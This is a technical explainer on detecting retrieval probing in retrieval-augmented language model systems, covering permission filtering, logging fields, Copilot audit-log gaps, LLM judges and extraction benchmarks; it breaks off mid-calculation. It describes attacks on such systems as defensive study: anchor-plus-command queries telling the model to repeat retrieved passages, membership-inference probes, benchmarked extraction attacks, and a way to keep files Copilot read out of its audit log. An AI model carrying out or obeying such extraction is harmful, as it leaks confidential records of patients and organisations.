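# Detecting Suspicious Retrieval Patterns in Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Systems

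## What retrieval probing is and why permissions do not settle it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using passages that the system fetches from a document collection when the question is asked. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020, and organisations now use it to build chat assistants that draw on their own files, such as contracts, patient records or paid research. Users usually cannot see the collection directly, but every answer reveals some of it. Retrieval probing means choosing questions carefully to find out what the collection holds, or to copy much of it, through the chat window alone. The operator's main evidence of probing is the record of which passages the system fetched, and for whom.

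### How a question becomes an answer

The operator first cuts the documents into passages, a step known as chunking. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a long passage blurs its central point, while a very short one loses its meaning. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The embeddings go into a database built for comparing them.

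When a user asks something, the system embeds the question too and measures how close it lies to each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only direction counts. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. Some systems use plain distance instead, and many add a reranker, a second model that reorders the shortlist more precisely.

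A permission filter first removes the passages that the user has no right to see. The system then sends the language model the question and the k remaining passages most similar to it, called the top-k.

Take a hospital assistant that serves doctors and accountants from one collection. An accountant asks what radiotherapy cost the hospital last quarter. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose that these had only two, the first for clinical content and the second for financial content, and that the question came out as (0.6, 0.8). With k set to 2 and four invented passages, the ranking looks like this:

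| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Open to the accountant? | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's radiotherapy bill, with treatment notes | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | No | No |
| Quarterly radiotherapy budget | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital payroll summary | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Radiotherapy dosing protocol | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | Yes | No |

The closest match is a patient's bill, which the filter removes. The payroll summary then takes its place in the results. Anyone who later reads the log will see payroll data next to the accountant's name, even though the accountant asked an innocent question that had nothing to do with pay.

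The order of the steps also matters. If the operator picked the top two before filtering, the model would receive only the budget. An accountant who noticed that some answers had oddly little detail might guess that the system had filtered something out.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) describe the pipeline formally in *RAG Security and Privacy*. A retriever takes the question *q* and the collection *D* and returns a small set of documents, *D<sub>q</sub>*. The model then produces its answer *y* from the pair (*q*, *D<sub>q</sub>*). Because *y* depends on *D<sub>q</sub>*, anyone who controls *q* and reads *y* learns something about *D*. Their eight-step pipeline has no permission filter, so the operator has to add one. Instructing the model not to reveal the passages is a poor substitute, because they report that earlier studies found such instructions only marginally effective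 against verbatim copying.

### What counts as probing

A sweep is a series of queries that together retrieve a large share of a collection. The most obvious case is an outside customer who pays for access to a research database and tries to copy it, but insiders can do it too. *Can Your RAG Pipeline Become a Data Exfiltration Vector?*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, gives an invented example of an employee who extracts an entire repository of financial records by submitting 4,000 structured queries over 72 hours, none of which would trigger an alert by itself. That is about 56 queries an hour, day and night, a pace that a script could easily keep up but that would be strange for a person.

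A prober can extract the text in two ways. In explicit extraction, the queries openly tell the model to repeat what it has retrieved. Arzanipour and colleagues split such a query into an anchor, which steers the retriever towards a topic, and a command, which tells the model to reproduce the passages. The prober repeats this process with new anchors. In implicit extraction, the prober asks ordinary-looking questions and pieces the answers together afterwards. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may detect explicit extraction, but implicit extraction contains very little such wording. The two look more alike in the retrieval record, because both require retrieving many passages for one user.

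A targeted probe is a query meant to reveal whether a particular document is in the collection, or what it contains. For example, a curious employee might ask about a colleague's disciplinary file or next quarter's redundancies. Sometimes the document's existence is itself the secret. If a hospital keeps a collection for patients in a treatment programme, anyone who learns that it includes a named patient's record knows that the patient is in the programme, even without reading the record.

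Security researchers call the attempt to establish this membership inference. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin. On one side the referee picks a document from inside the collection, and on the other side a document from outside it.
2. The prober submits a query and receives the system's answer, along with the document in question.
3. The prober guesses which side the coin fell on.

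Blind guessing wins half the time. The system protects membership if no prober with realistic computing power can beat that rate by more than a negligible margin, whichever document the referee picks. The game allows a single query, so a targeted probe can finish without triggering an alarm based on query volume.

A role misfit is a retrieval that is unusual for people who do the user's job, whether or not the system permits it. In the hospital example, accountants can open the dosing protocol, perhaps because nobody saw a reason to restrict it. It is still unusual for an accountant to spend an afternoon reading dosing protocols. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a pharmacy audit, so a misfit is a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself. Role misfits are most useful for detecting stolen accounts, because an intruder who logs in with a valid password has the owner's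 permissions but does not share the owner's habits.

AI agents complicate this. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a task for a user, and it may send dozens of queries to finish a task that the user described in one sentence. The log can then show something close to a sweep, or a document far outside the user's job, even though no person set out to get it. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, according to data from Microsoft, which sells such tools (cited in John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, Fortune).

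Arzanipour and colleagues classify probers by their access. "Observers" can only send queries and read answers, while "insiders" can also inspect the system's internals, including the stored embeddings. An employee who probes the system only through a chat window is therefore an observer, despite working for the company. Retrieval records provide evidence about observers, but they don't capture someone who copies the database files directly, because that person sends no queries.

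### What a permission filter stops

People who discuss leaks from these systems often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Some content is off limits to the user, as when the hospital's settings bar the accountant from seeing the patient's bill. A permission filter handles this case if the permissions are correct and each passage carries the permissions of its source document. If either condition fails, the filter lets the passage through without reporting an error.

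Other content is open to the user only through oversharing, which means that people have access to a document they were never meant to read. Suppose a personnel manager saves a list of planned redundancies to a site that the whole hospital can open. The filter then passes the file on to the accountant because it correctly applies permissions that are too broad.

Some content is also permitted piece by piece but not meant to be taken as a whole. A subscriber to a legal database may read any article in it, but the publisher did not sell the subscriber a copy of the database. A doctor on night duty may need to open any patient's record, but the hospital did not mean one doctor to go through them all. The filter should not remove any single passage in these cases. It checks one passage against one user at one moment and keeps no count of earlier retrievals, so all 4,000 queries in the Kiteworks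 scenario could pass it.

A permission filter therefore blocks only content the user isn't allowed to see, and only where the permissions are correct. Better settings could in principle fix oversharing, but no setting on an individual document can prevent piecemeal copying, which requires limiting the total retrieved across many queries.

The difference also affects how to respond to an alert. If the alert concerns an overshared file, the urgent job is to restrict access to the file, and the employee who came across it may have done nothing wrong. A sweep of permitted articles involves no access that needs restricting, so the job is to find out what the account holder is doing.

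### Workplace assistants and old sharing settings

A comic TikTok sketch drew wide attention to oversharing in December 2026. Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, wrote and performed it. In the sketch, as John describes it, an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft Copilot, a workplace assistant, for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked as not for sharing and advises her to plan around losing her job in February.

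Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, told Fortune that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents and raised $125 million in August 2026 to do so. Bargury did not name any customers or say how many cases there were. He also did not say whether the employees lacked permission or had permission that nobody meant to give them, and only the second would be oversharing.

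Microsoft's position fits the second reading. The company says Copilot shows users only material they already have at least view permission for. It also names oversharing as one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot, and it publishes a plan for fixing it. The usual causes are sites open to the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

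Customers seem to take the danger seriously. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. CoreView, the firm behind the survey, is also a vendor, and the figure measures worry rather than the number of leaks.

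An assistant is usually said to make old sharing mistakes worse, even though it opens nothing that was closed, because it removes the effort of searching. An opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity outlet, gives the example of an old finance folder that half a department could technically open. Finding it meant knowing it existed and searching hundreds of files by hand, and almost nobody bothered, so the folder stayed private in practice. An assistant asked to summarise everything the company knows about a client searches every file the user may open, in seconds, and the forgotten folder turns up in the answer. Bargury makes the same argument about permission systems in general, saying that their designers relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, which does not work on software.

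This argument rests on a mechanism, and neither source quantifies the effect. It is hard to fault as far as it goes, because searching plainly takes less effort than it used to, and any protection that depended on that effort has weakened too. The column adds that conventional data loss prevention tools monitor email, messages and uploads, so they miss an employee who reads a summary in a chat window without downloading a file.

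Controls other than permissions can also fail. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "confidential", despite policies that should have prevented it from using them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is believable, since the emails were the users' own drafts and sent messages. The labelling policy failed while the permissions stayed intact, and the incident is weak evidence for the Brenda scenario.

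Bargury advises companies to stop relying on keeping sensitive files out of reach. In remarks to Fortune that People Matters also reports, Bargury compares that effort to Whac-a-Mole and says companies should assume that agents will find sensitive data: "Focus on detecting those activities and reacting fast." This advice also describes Zenity's product, but the case for detection does not depend on Zenity, because even perfect permissions would not stop piecemeal copying.

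### What OWASP asks for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes widely used lists of software risks, including a top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 list includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry on the part of a RAG system that stores and compares embeddings. Its first recommendation is a permission-aware store, meaning a database that returns each passage only to users allowed to see it, with strict partitions between groups of users. OWASP also advises operators to classify the material in the collection and check where it came from.

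The entry has one sentence on monitoring, which tells operators to keep detailed, immutable logs of retrieval activity so that they can detect suspicious behaviour and respond promptly. Immutable means that nobody can alter a log record after the system has written it. The entry's three attack scenarios are a CV with hidden instructions, a leak between groups that share a database, and a model that becomes less empathetic once it has documents to draw on. None involves a user with valid permissions who asks for too much information.

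OWASP moved the entry from eighth place to ninth in the new edition it published on August 3 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions a risk close to membership inference: where several customers share one system, an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even with authentication in place. A neighbouring entry covers everything the model receives that the user does not see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, includes policy text retrieved by RAG systems in this category and quotes OWASP's advice to treat none of it as secret. A RAG operator therefore has to run the permission filter before the model, since any passage that gets past the filter may reach the user.

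Like the 2025 scenarios, academic work leans towards what attackers put into a collection. Data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents, is the largest topic in the literature that Mu and colleagues chart, at 28.4%, compared with 14.9% for general defence frameworks and 10.4% for privacy preservation. An operator who fully follows the 2025 OWASP entry will have a tamper-proof log of every retrieval but no instructions for distinguishing a sweep of the collection from heavy legitimate use.

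## What to record about each retrieval

Nobody can tell a sweep from heavy legitimate use with a log that records only that a search took place, and default settings may record little more. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for tracing software that uses AI models, includes a record for retrievals. The operator has to switch on its two most useful fields, the query text and the list of returned documents with their scores. The record has no field for the user's role or for passages that a permission filter removed.

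### The fields of a retrieval event

A retrieval event is the log record of one retrieval. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance framework for company AI systems, lists the minimum fields: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision with a reason code, and the source identifiers and versions. Detecting probing requires a few more fields.

| Field | What needs it |
|---|---|
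| Time and session | Sweep detection, to measure pace and group related queries |
| Person, and role at that moment | Role-misfit detection |
| Agent and originating request | All detectors, to attribute automated retrievals |
| Query text or embedding | Detection of targeted probes and explicit extraction |
| Document and passage identifiers, with versions | Sweep detection, to count how much of the collection a user has retrieved |
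| Similarity scores | Detection of targeted probes, which may match one document unusually well |
| Sensitivity labels | Role-misfit detection, and deciding which alerts to read first |
| Passages the filter removed | Detection of attempts to reach forbidden content |
| Passages the model received, and those it cited | Working out what leaked after an alert |

The recorded role has to be the one the person held at the time of the retrieval. If a nurse moves to the accounts department in March and the operator later looks up roles in the current staff directory, the nurse's January retrievals will look like an accountant reading patient notes.

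Operators also need both document and passage identifiers, because twenty passages from one long manual cover much less of a collection than one passage from each of twenty contracts. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes a research system with auditable retrieval, adds the index version and the rewritten query to the record. Passage identifiers may change when the operator splits the documents again, so without the index version a detector could count old material as new. The rewritten query is useful because many systems rephrase the user's question before searching.

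Logging the label of every retrieved item helps when another control fails. One example is the Copilot fault with confidential emails, which ITPro says was discovered on 21 January 2026. An operator who had logged the labels could have listed the affected emails with one search.

Here is a complete record for the hospital accountant's question about radiotherapy costs, with invented identifiers and the same scores as before:

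```
{
  "event_id": "ret-000317",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "person": "u-2291",
  "role_at_time": "accountant",
  "session": "s-88107",
  "agent": null,
  "originating_request": "req-55140",
  "query_typed": "What did radiotherapy cost us last quarter?",
  "query_searched": "radiotherapy cost Q3 2026",
  "query_embedding": [0.6, 0.8],
  "index_version": "2026-12-01",
  "k": 2,
  "sent_to_model": [
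    {"document": "bud-114", "passage": 3, "version": 6,
     "score": 0.94, "label": "internal", "cited": true},
    {"document": "pay-020", "passage": 1, "version": 2,
     "score": 0.80, "label": "staff-confidential", "cited": false}
  ],
  "removed_by_filter": [
    {"document": "bill-7731", "passage": 2, "version": 1,
     "score": 0.96, "label": "patient-confidential",
     "reason": "role not permitted"}
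  ]
}
```

The model received the payroll summary but did not cite it in the answer, so the accountant may or may not have seen information from it. *ProvenAI* (2026), which proposes a way to trace how evidence shapes an answer, points out that a model may receive ten passages, cite two and still draw on the other eight. Sweep detection should therefore count every passage sent to the model. Citations are more useful later, when an investigator wants to know what the user probably read.

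### Why removed passages matter

A single removed passage, like the patient's bill in this record, is weak evidence, because almost any question about hospital costs will match somebody's bill. Repeated removals are stronger evidence, because an employee whose questions keep matching redundancy files they cannot open may be looking for those files. The returned passages would not show this, since they are just the permitted material that ranked next.

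Whether the operator can log forbidden passages that match a query depends on when the system filters them out. A system that filters before the search compares the query only with passages the user may see, so the results don't show attempts to reach forbidden ones. A system that filters after the search ranks all the passages first and can log each forbidden one as it removes it.

An operator who filters first can recover the signal by running a second, unfiltered search solely for the log, after the user has received the answer. This search should return identifiers and scores but no text, and its results must never reach the model. It roughly doubles the search work, although the operator could limit it to a sample of queries. It also requires a logging service that can search the whole collection, which would make that service an attractive target for intruders.

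### Filtering before or after the search

Filtering before the search is safer than filtering after it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after the search as the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the database has already returned the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model.

Filtering results after retrieval can also leak information, even when the filter works. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied widely used databases and text-search systems that run a query over all the data and then hide what the user may not see. Response times in the databases and relevance scores in the text-search systems depended on the hidden data. A legitimate user could reconstruct whole hidden records from the response times and approximate hidden text from the scores.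 The attacks need flexible queries that a chat window may not pass on, and the paper does not test embedding search. But many RAG systems combine embeddings with keyword search, so an operator should check whether the keyword search ranks results using statistics from hidden documents.

Measurements of direct leakage differ, possibly because they count different things. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built a test system shared by three invented departments. Without permission checks, 98–100% of queries aimed at another department's material retrieved some of it. With checks, none did, even when the filter ran after the search. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, cites a study in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of ordinary queries. A passage that is retrieved and then filtered out counts as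 an exposure if one measures what leaves the database, but not if one measures what passes the filter.

One drawback of late filtering is lower-quality results. Arceo and Narsing's system fetched five times as many passages as it needed so that enough would remain after filtering. They measured recall as the share of the passages the user should have received that appeared in the top five. Recall was perfect with 100 passages in the collection, but fell to 0.1 with 1,000 and to 0.002 with 50,000, because other departments' passages crowded out the user's own.

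That was a synthetic test, and the loss isn't inevitable. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of what AI agents may retrieve for different audiences, found no difference in recall between early and late filtering. Its late filter examined 20 candidates and faced only eight distractors, so it never ran out of permitted items. Late filtering therefore works tolerably well when the user may read most of what matches, but badly when nearly everything relevant is off limits.

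Early filtering also has drawbacks. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes one version that builds a separate index for each role. This makes searches efficient, but if ten roles can access a passage, the operator stores it ten times. Storing permissions as labels on each passage avoids the copies, but a policy change may mean relabelling many passages.

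| | Filter before the search | Filter after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Forbidden passages stay in the database | One faulty filter can let them reach the model |
| Cost | Relabelling, or duplicate storage | Wasted searching, and possibly poorer answers |
| What the operator can log | Permitted passages only, unless a second search runs | Removed passages and their scores |

The worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters on labels during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate store. If the later check removes a document, the label filter missed it, so the operator should treat the removal as a fault to repair before suspecting the user.

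### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a gap that Zack Korman, the security company's chief technology officer, found in Microsoft's audit log on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on it. The log normally listed a file when an employee asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it. But if Copilot's answer didn't link to the file, the log omitted the file, even though Copilot had read it. This sometimes happened by chance, and a user could also cause it deliberately for any file.

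Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July Microsoft marked the report to show that it was trying to reproduce the problem, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that lets customers track a known flaw, because the fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's stated policy. Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating that would have required a number. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to notify customers.

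The details of the correspondence come from Korman, who accepts that withholding the number was consistent with the rating but thinks customers needed to know. Microsoft's rating and fix leave little doubt that the flaw was real. Michael Bargury of Zenity had already shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Companies that used Copilot before the fix may have incomplete records of who read what, which would also leave gaps in any picture of normal behaviour they built from those months.

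Korman does not establish the cause, but the pattern suggests the log entry depended on what the answer displayed. An operator can prevent this kind of failure by having the retrieval service write the event when it returns the passages, before the model begins its answer. A request about the wording or format of the answer then cannot affect the log. For the most sensitive collections, the service could also withhold the passages whenever it fails to write the event.

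*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, found retrieval and citation logging on the platforms of four large vendors and rated it ready to deploy. It also warns that models generate the citations themselves, with no independent check, and that the logs are not tamper-evident, so someone could alter them undetected. Operators who want the immutable log that OWASP recommends will have to add that protection.

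Microsoft also failed to log some changes to the assistants themselves. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports tests of Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log missed changes to an agent's sign-in, sharing and logging settings, and the publication of new versions. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record. Anonymous conversations do not produce the usual Copilot audit event either. Microsoft fixed the problem in October, but in later tests two of the four types of event were again logged only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce this.

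Korman and Knowles both found these gaps by performing an action and then checking the log for it. An operator can run the same check daily, with a test account that retrieves a known document and an alarm that sounds if the matching event doesn't appear in the log.

### What Copilot's audit records contain now

Microsoft's current documentation describes records that include the user, the time, the agent and its version, and every file or message that Copilot accessed to answer. For each item, the record includes an identifier, a sensitivity label, the type of access and whether access succeeded. If a policy blocked access to an item, the record can include details of the policy, which gives a partial view of removed material. It is unclear from the documentation whether this covers a file that the search skipped because the user lacked permission to open it.

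The documented fields don't include similarity scores, passage identifiers or the user's role, all of which would be useful to a detector. The audit record holds identifiers for the prompt and the response, and a separate Microsoft tool attempts to fetch the text. The operator can add the role from a staff directory, preferably on the day of the event.

In one sample record in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, an employee used Copilot inside a Word document, but the list of accessed resources is empty. The document's name appears only in another field, which describes where the user was working. A detector that reads only the list of accessed resources would count no documents for that event.

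### When an agent retrieves for a person

Many agents sign in through a shared service account, using one login for everyone they serve. The log then attributes every retrieval to something like "hr-assistant", and nobody can work out how much of the collection any one employee has seen. Arceo and Narsing warn that an agent using its own credentials may also fetch material the requester has no right to see.

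With delegated credentials, the agent instead uses a digital pass that is issued for one person and limits the agent to what that person may see. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting a program limited access on a user's behalf, can support this. A good pass names both the agent and the person, because an investigator will want to know whether the employee or a program wrote the queries.

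Standards bodies have yet to settle the details. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and how to log them so that nobody can tamper with the record. The draft sets no rules, and RAG is outside the project's scope. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on NIST's next steps, Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses.

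An operator can attach identifiers for the person, the agent and the originating request to every retrieval event. Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare for an appraisal meeting, and the agent runs 30 searches. The log should hold 30 retrieval events, each with its own query and results, and all with the same request identifier. Merging them into one event would hide which query fetched which document. Without the shared identifier, the manager would seem to have made 30 separate requests, which could distort the operator's estimate of normal volume.

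The server should assign the request number when the person's message arrives, and every later step should carry that number, including any work the agent passes to another agent. If an agent runs on a timer, the event should record who set up the agent and which schedule started it. Detectors should compare the retrievals with the job of the person named in the event, since an agent has no job of its own.

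If software on the user's computer directs the agent's searches, someone who tampers with it can bypass both the permission checks and the log. Arceo and Narsing recommend running the agent's steps on the server and recording them there, which added about three seconds per request in their tests.

### The privacy cost of keeping queries

Employees may ask a chat assistant things they would hesitate to ask a colleague, such as how long sick pay lasts or how to report a manager. A year of these logged questions can reveal illnesses, pregnancies and plans to leave. OpenTelemetry marks its query-text field as potentially sensitive. Storing embeddings instead of text gives only limited protection, because anyone with the same embedding model can embed a guess, such as a question about maternity leave, and compare it with the stored embeddings.

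European guidance leaves much of the balance between monitoring and data protection to the operator. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out general principles in its revised guidance on generative AI but prescribes no specific technical measures (EDPS, 2025). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas lists monitoring among the security safeguards, along with encryption and access control. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, issued guidance specifically on RAG, dated 17 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Supervisory Authorities of Federal and State Governments adopted guidance*). It considers how far adding retrieval changes the data protection assessment of an AI system. *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, draws on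 the German guidance and includes minimal logging among its suggested safeguards.

Operators need records to monitor for security, but keeping less data better protects privacy. One way to reconcile these goals is to justify each recorded field by the detector that uses it. For example, an operator with no detector for targeted probes has a weaker case for keeping the text of every query.

Different fields can also be kept for different lengths of time. Investigators need the query text to judge a recent alert, so keeping it for a few weeks may be enough unless a case is open. Document identifiers and times reveal less, and a slow sweep may take months to show up in them, which is a reason to keep them longer. For comparison, Microsoft keeps its audit records of employees' use of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. An immutable log can still expire, as long as the system deletes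 whole batches on schedule and nobody can remove single records earlier.

The operator should restrict who can read the log. Detectors can work with coded user numbers, as in the example record. A separate office can hold the list that links numbers to names and open it only for a specific alert, and the system should record each lookup. Line managers should have no access. Staff should know what the assistant records, and why, before they use it. It is also best to leave document titles out of the log, because the titles of removed passages would show anyone who reads it which secret files exist.

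## What a single query can reveal

A new account has no history, and someone probing for a single document may need only a few questions. In these cases the operator has to judge each query by itself, using the wording of the question, the similarity scores of the retrieved passages, and any planted markers that appear in the answer.

### Judging the wording

The most direct check is to have a language model, called an LLM judge, read each question before the search and decide whether it looks like an ordinary request or an attempt to get at hidden text. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for malicious prompts, on six published attacks, three that extract text and three that test membership. Depending on the attack, GPT-4o flagged 63% to 100%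 of the queries and Lakera Guard flagged 7% to 100%. GPT-4o flagged only 0.2% of ordinary questions from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions.

Naseh and colleagues then built the Interrogation Attack, a membership attack that uses natural questions. The prober already has a copy of the target document and asks about 30 questions that the system would struggle to answer without it. The more questions the system answers correctly, the more likely it is that the document is in the collection. GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of these questions and Lakera Guard flagged 5%. Lakera Guard also flagged 12.6% of the questions in a medical chatbot dataset, so it would have blocked patients' questions more often than the prober's.

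Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *E-MIA* with exam-style questions, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. Three filters for malicious prompts let through at least 99.7% of these questions.

Even a very capable judge can't tell from the question alone whether a doctor or a prober is asking about the dose used in a trial, because the question reads the same from either. A newer judge would probably do better than GPT-4o, an old model by now, on borderline wording.

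### The KDD 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks against four defences under the same conditions. It uses four datasets: patients' conversations with doctors, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions.

One defence is an LLM judge that rejects suspicious questions. Another is a similarity cutoff, which drops any retrieved passage that matches the question too weakly. The other two are instructions to the model that writes the answer, one to withhold sensitive text and one to summarise the retrieved passages.

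The judge blocked most queries from five of the attacks but was ineffective against IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions about topics in the collection's field. All five blocked attacks used the same command to repeat the retrieved text, so this was close to a test of one command. Naseh and colleagues tried more varied wordings, so their results are better evidence that judges can detect explicit extraction in general.

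A prober who drops the command gets less verbatim text, because the model then answers mostly in its own words. On a Chinese medical dataset that Qi and colleagues added, the wording of IKEA's answers overlapped with the retrieved text by 0.23%, compared with 53% for DGEA, an attack that asks for copies. The scoring exaggerates this gap, since it compares IKEA's single-paragraph answer with all the retrieved passages joined together. Paraphrase is still a real loss to someone copying a novel, but it matters much less to someone who wants the facts in a patient's record.

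The benchmark's retrieval score is easy to mistake for coverage, which is the share of the collection that a user has retrieved. The score is

$$\frac{\text{distinct target documents retrieved}}{\text{all passages returned, counting repeats}}$$

Suppose that a prober wants everything in the collection, and that 200 queries return five passages each. If 600 of those 1,000 passages are distinct, the score is 60%. It is 60% whether the collection holds 1,000 passages or 500,000, although coverage is 60% in the first case and 0.12% in the second. The score therefore measures how rarely the prober retrieves the same thing twice. These are the averages over the four datasets:

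| Attack | How it chooses what to search for | Asks for copies? | Score, no defence | Score, similarity cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TT | Random sentences from a language model | Yes | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| R-TK | Random fragments of words | Yes | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| R-EB | Random points typical of English text | Yes | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Points far from anything retrieved so far | Yes | 60.9% | 24.0% |
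| CopyBreak | New topics, and text adjoining what it has extracted | Yes | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Topics in the collection's field | No | 24.5% | 31.3% |

IKEA's score rose when the cutoff was in place, even though a cutoff can only remove passages. This is probably because it removed more repeats than new documents. For example, 245 distinct documents among 1,000 passages give a score of 24.5%. If the cutoff leaves 600 passages containing 188 distinct documents, the score rises to 31.3%, but the prober has fewer documents.

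### Scores that are too low

The cutoff hurt R-EB and DGEA most because each picks a point in the space of embeddings and then assembles a query that lands near it. The collection may have nothing there, in which case even the nearest passage is a poor match. On the patient conversations, the similarity scores for these two attacks clustered around 0.2. CopyBreak builds on text it has already extracted, and IKEA favours topics that have already produced answers, so their queries relate to what the collection contains. Their scores centred on about 0.4.

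Qi and colleagues varied the cutoff. Values up to 0 made no difference, because nearly every score was above 0. At 0.3, retrieval fell notably for the four random and optimised attacks but much less for CopyBreak and IKEA. At 0.5 and 0.7, retrieval fell almost to zero for nearly all the attacks. But recall dropped sharply as the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.7, because the system was also discarding passages that ordinary users needed.

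Of these three cutoffs, a normal service could tolerate only 0.3, which mainly stops the cruder attacks. Some of those would often fail anyway. For example, DGEA plans its queries with an embedding model, and its score dropped sharply when the system used a different one. An outsider would usually have no way of knowing which model the system uses.

The same pattern appeared in other languages. The cutoff reduced DGEA's score from 51% to 29% on Chinese medical data and from 39.5% to 19.5% on Vietnamese medical data, while IKEA's score fell by only about two percentage points in each language.

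An operator shouldn't copy the value 0.3, because different embedding models produce different ranges of scores. It is better to plot the top scores of a few thousand past questions and see where the low tail begins. Logging weak matches may also be better than discarding them. One low score usually means a typo or a question that the collection can't answer, but a long run of low scores from one account is odd.

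### Scores that are too high

Targeted probes tend to produce unusually high scores. The prober usually puts some of the target document's text or details into the question, which brings the question very close to that document and to no other. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, used this observation to build a detector called Mirabel. Instead of applying one fixed cutoff, Mirabel estimates how high the best match for each question could be by chance:

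1. Compute the similarity between the question and each of the *n* documents.
2. Set the highest score aside.
3. Calculate the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* of the remaining scores. The standard deviation measures how widely they spread around the mean.
4. Calculate the threshold *τ* from the formula below.
5. If the highest score exceeds *τ*, flag the question and record the matching document as the suspected target.

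$$\tau = m + s\sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{c\,s}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}, \qquad c=-\ln(-\ln(1-\rho))$$

The formula comes from the statistics of extreme values. If *n* scores follow a bell curve, the highest will lie roughly *s*√(2 ln *n*) above the mean. This distance grows with the size of the collection because a larger collection has more chances to contain a close match. The highest score varies from question to question, and for large *n* it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose width is *s*/√(2 ln *n*). The value of *c* sets how many of these widths to allow before raising an alarm.

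The operator chooses *ρ*, the share of innocent questions that Mirabel may flag. Under the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the highest score stays within *c* widths is exp(−e<sup>−c</sup>). Setting this equal to 1 − *ρ* and solving for *c* gives the expression above.

Take a collection with *n* = 10,000, *m* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.08, and let *ρ* = 0.05:

- √(2 ln 10,000) is 4.29, so the first two terms give 0.30 + 0.08 × 4.29 = 0.643.
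- *c* = −ln(−ln 0.95) = 2.97, so the last term is 2.97 × 0.08 / 4.29 = 0.055.
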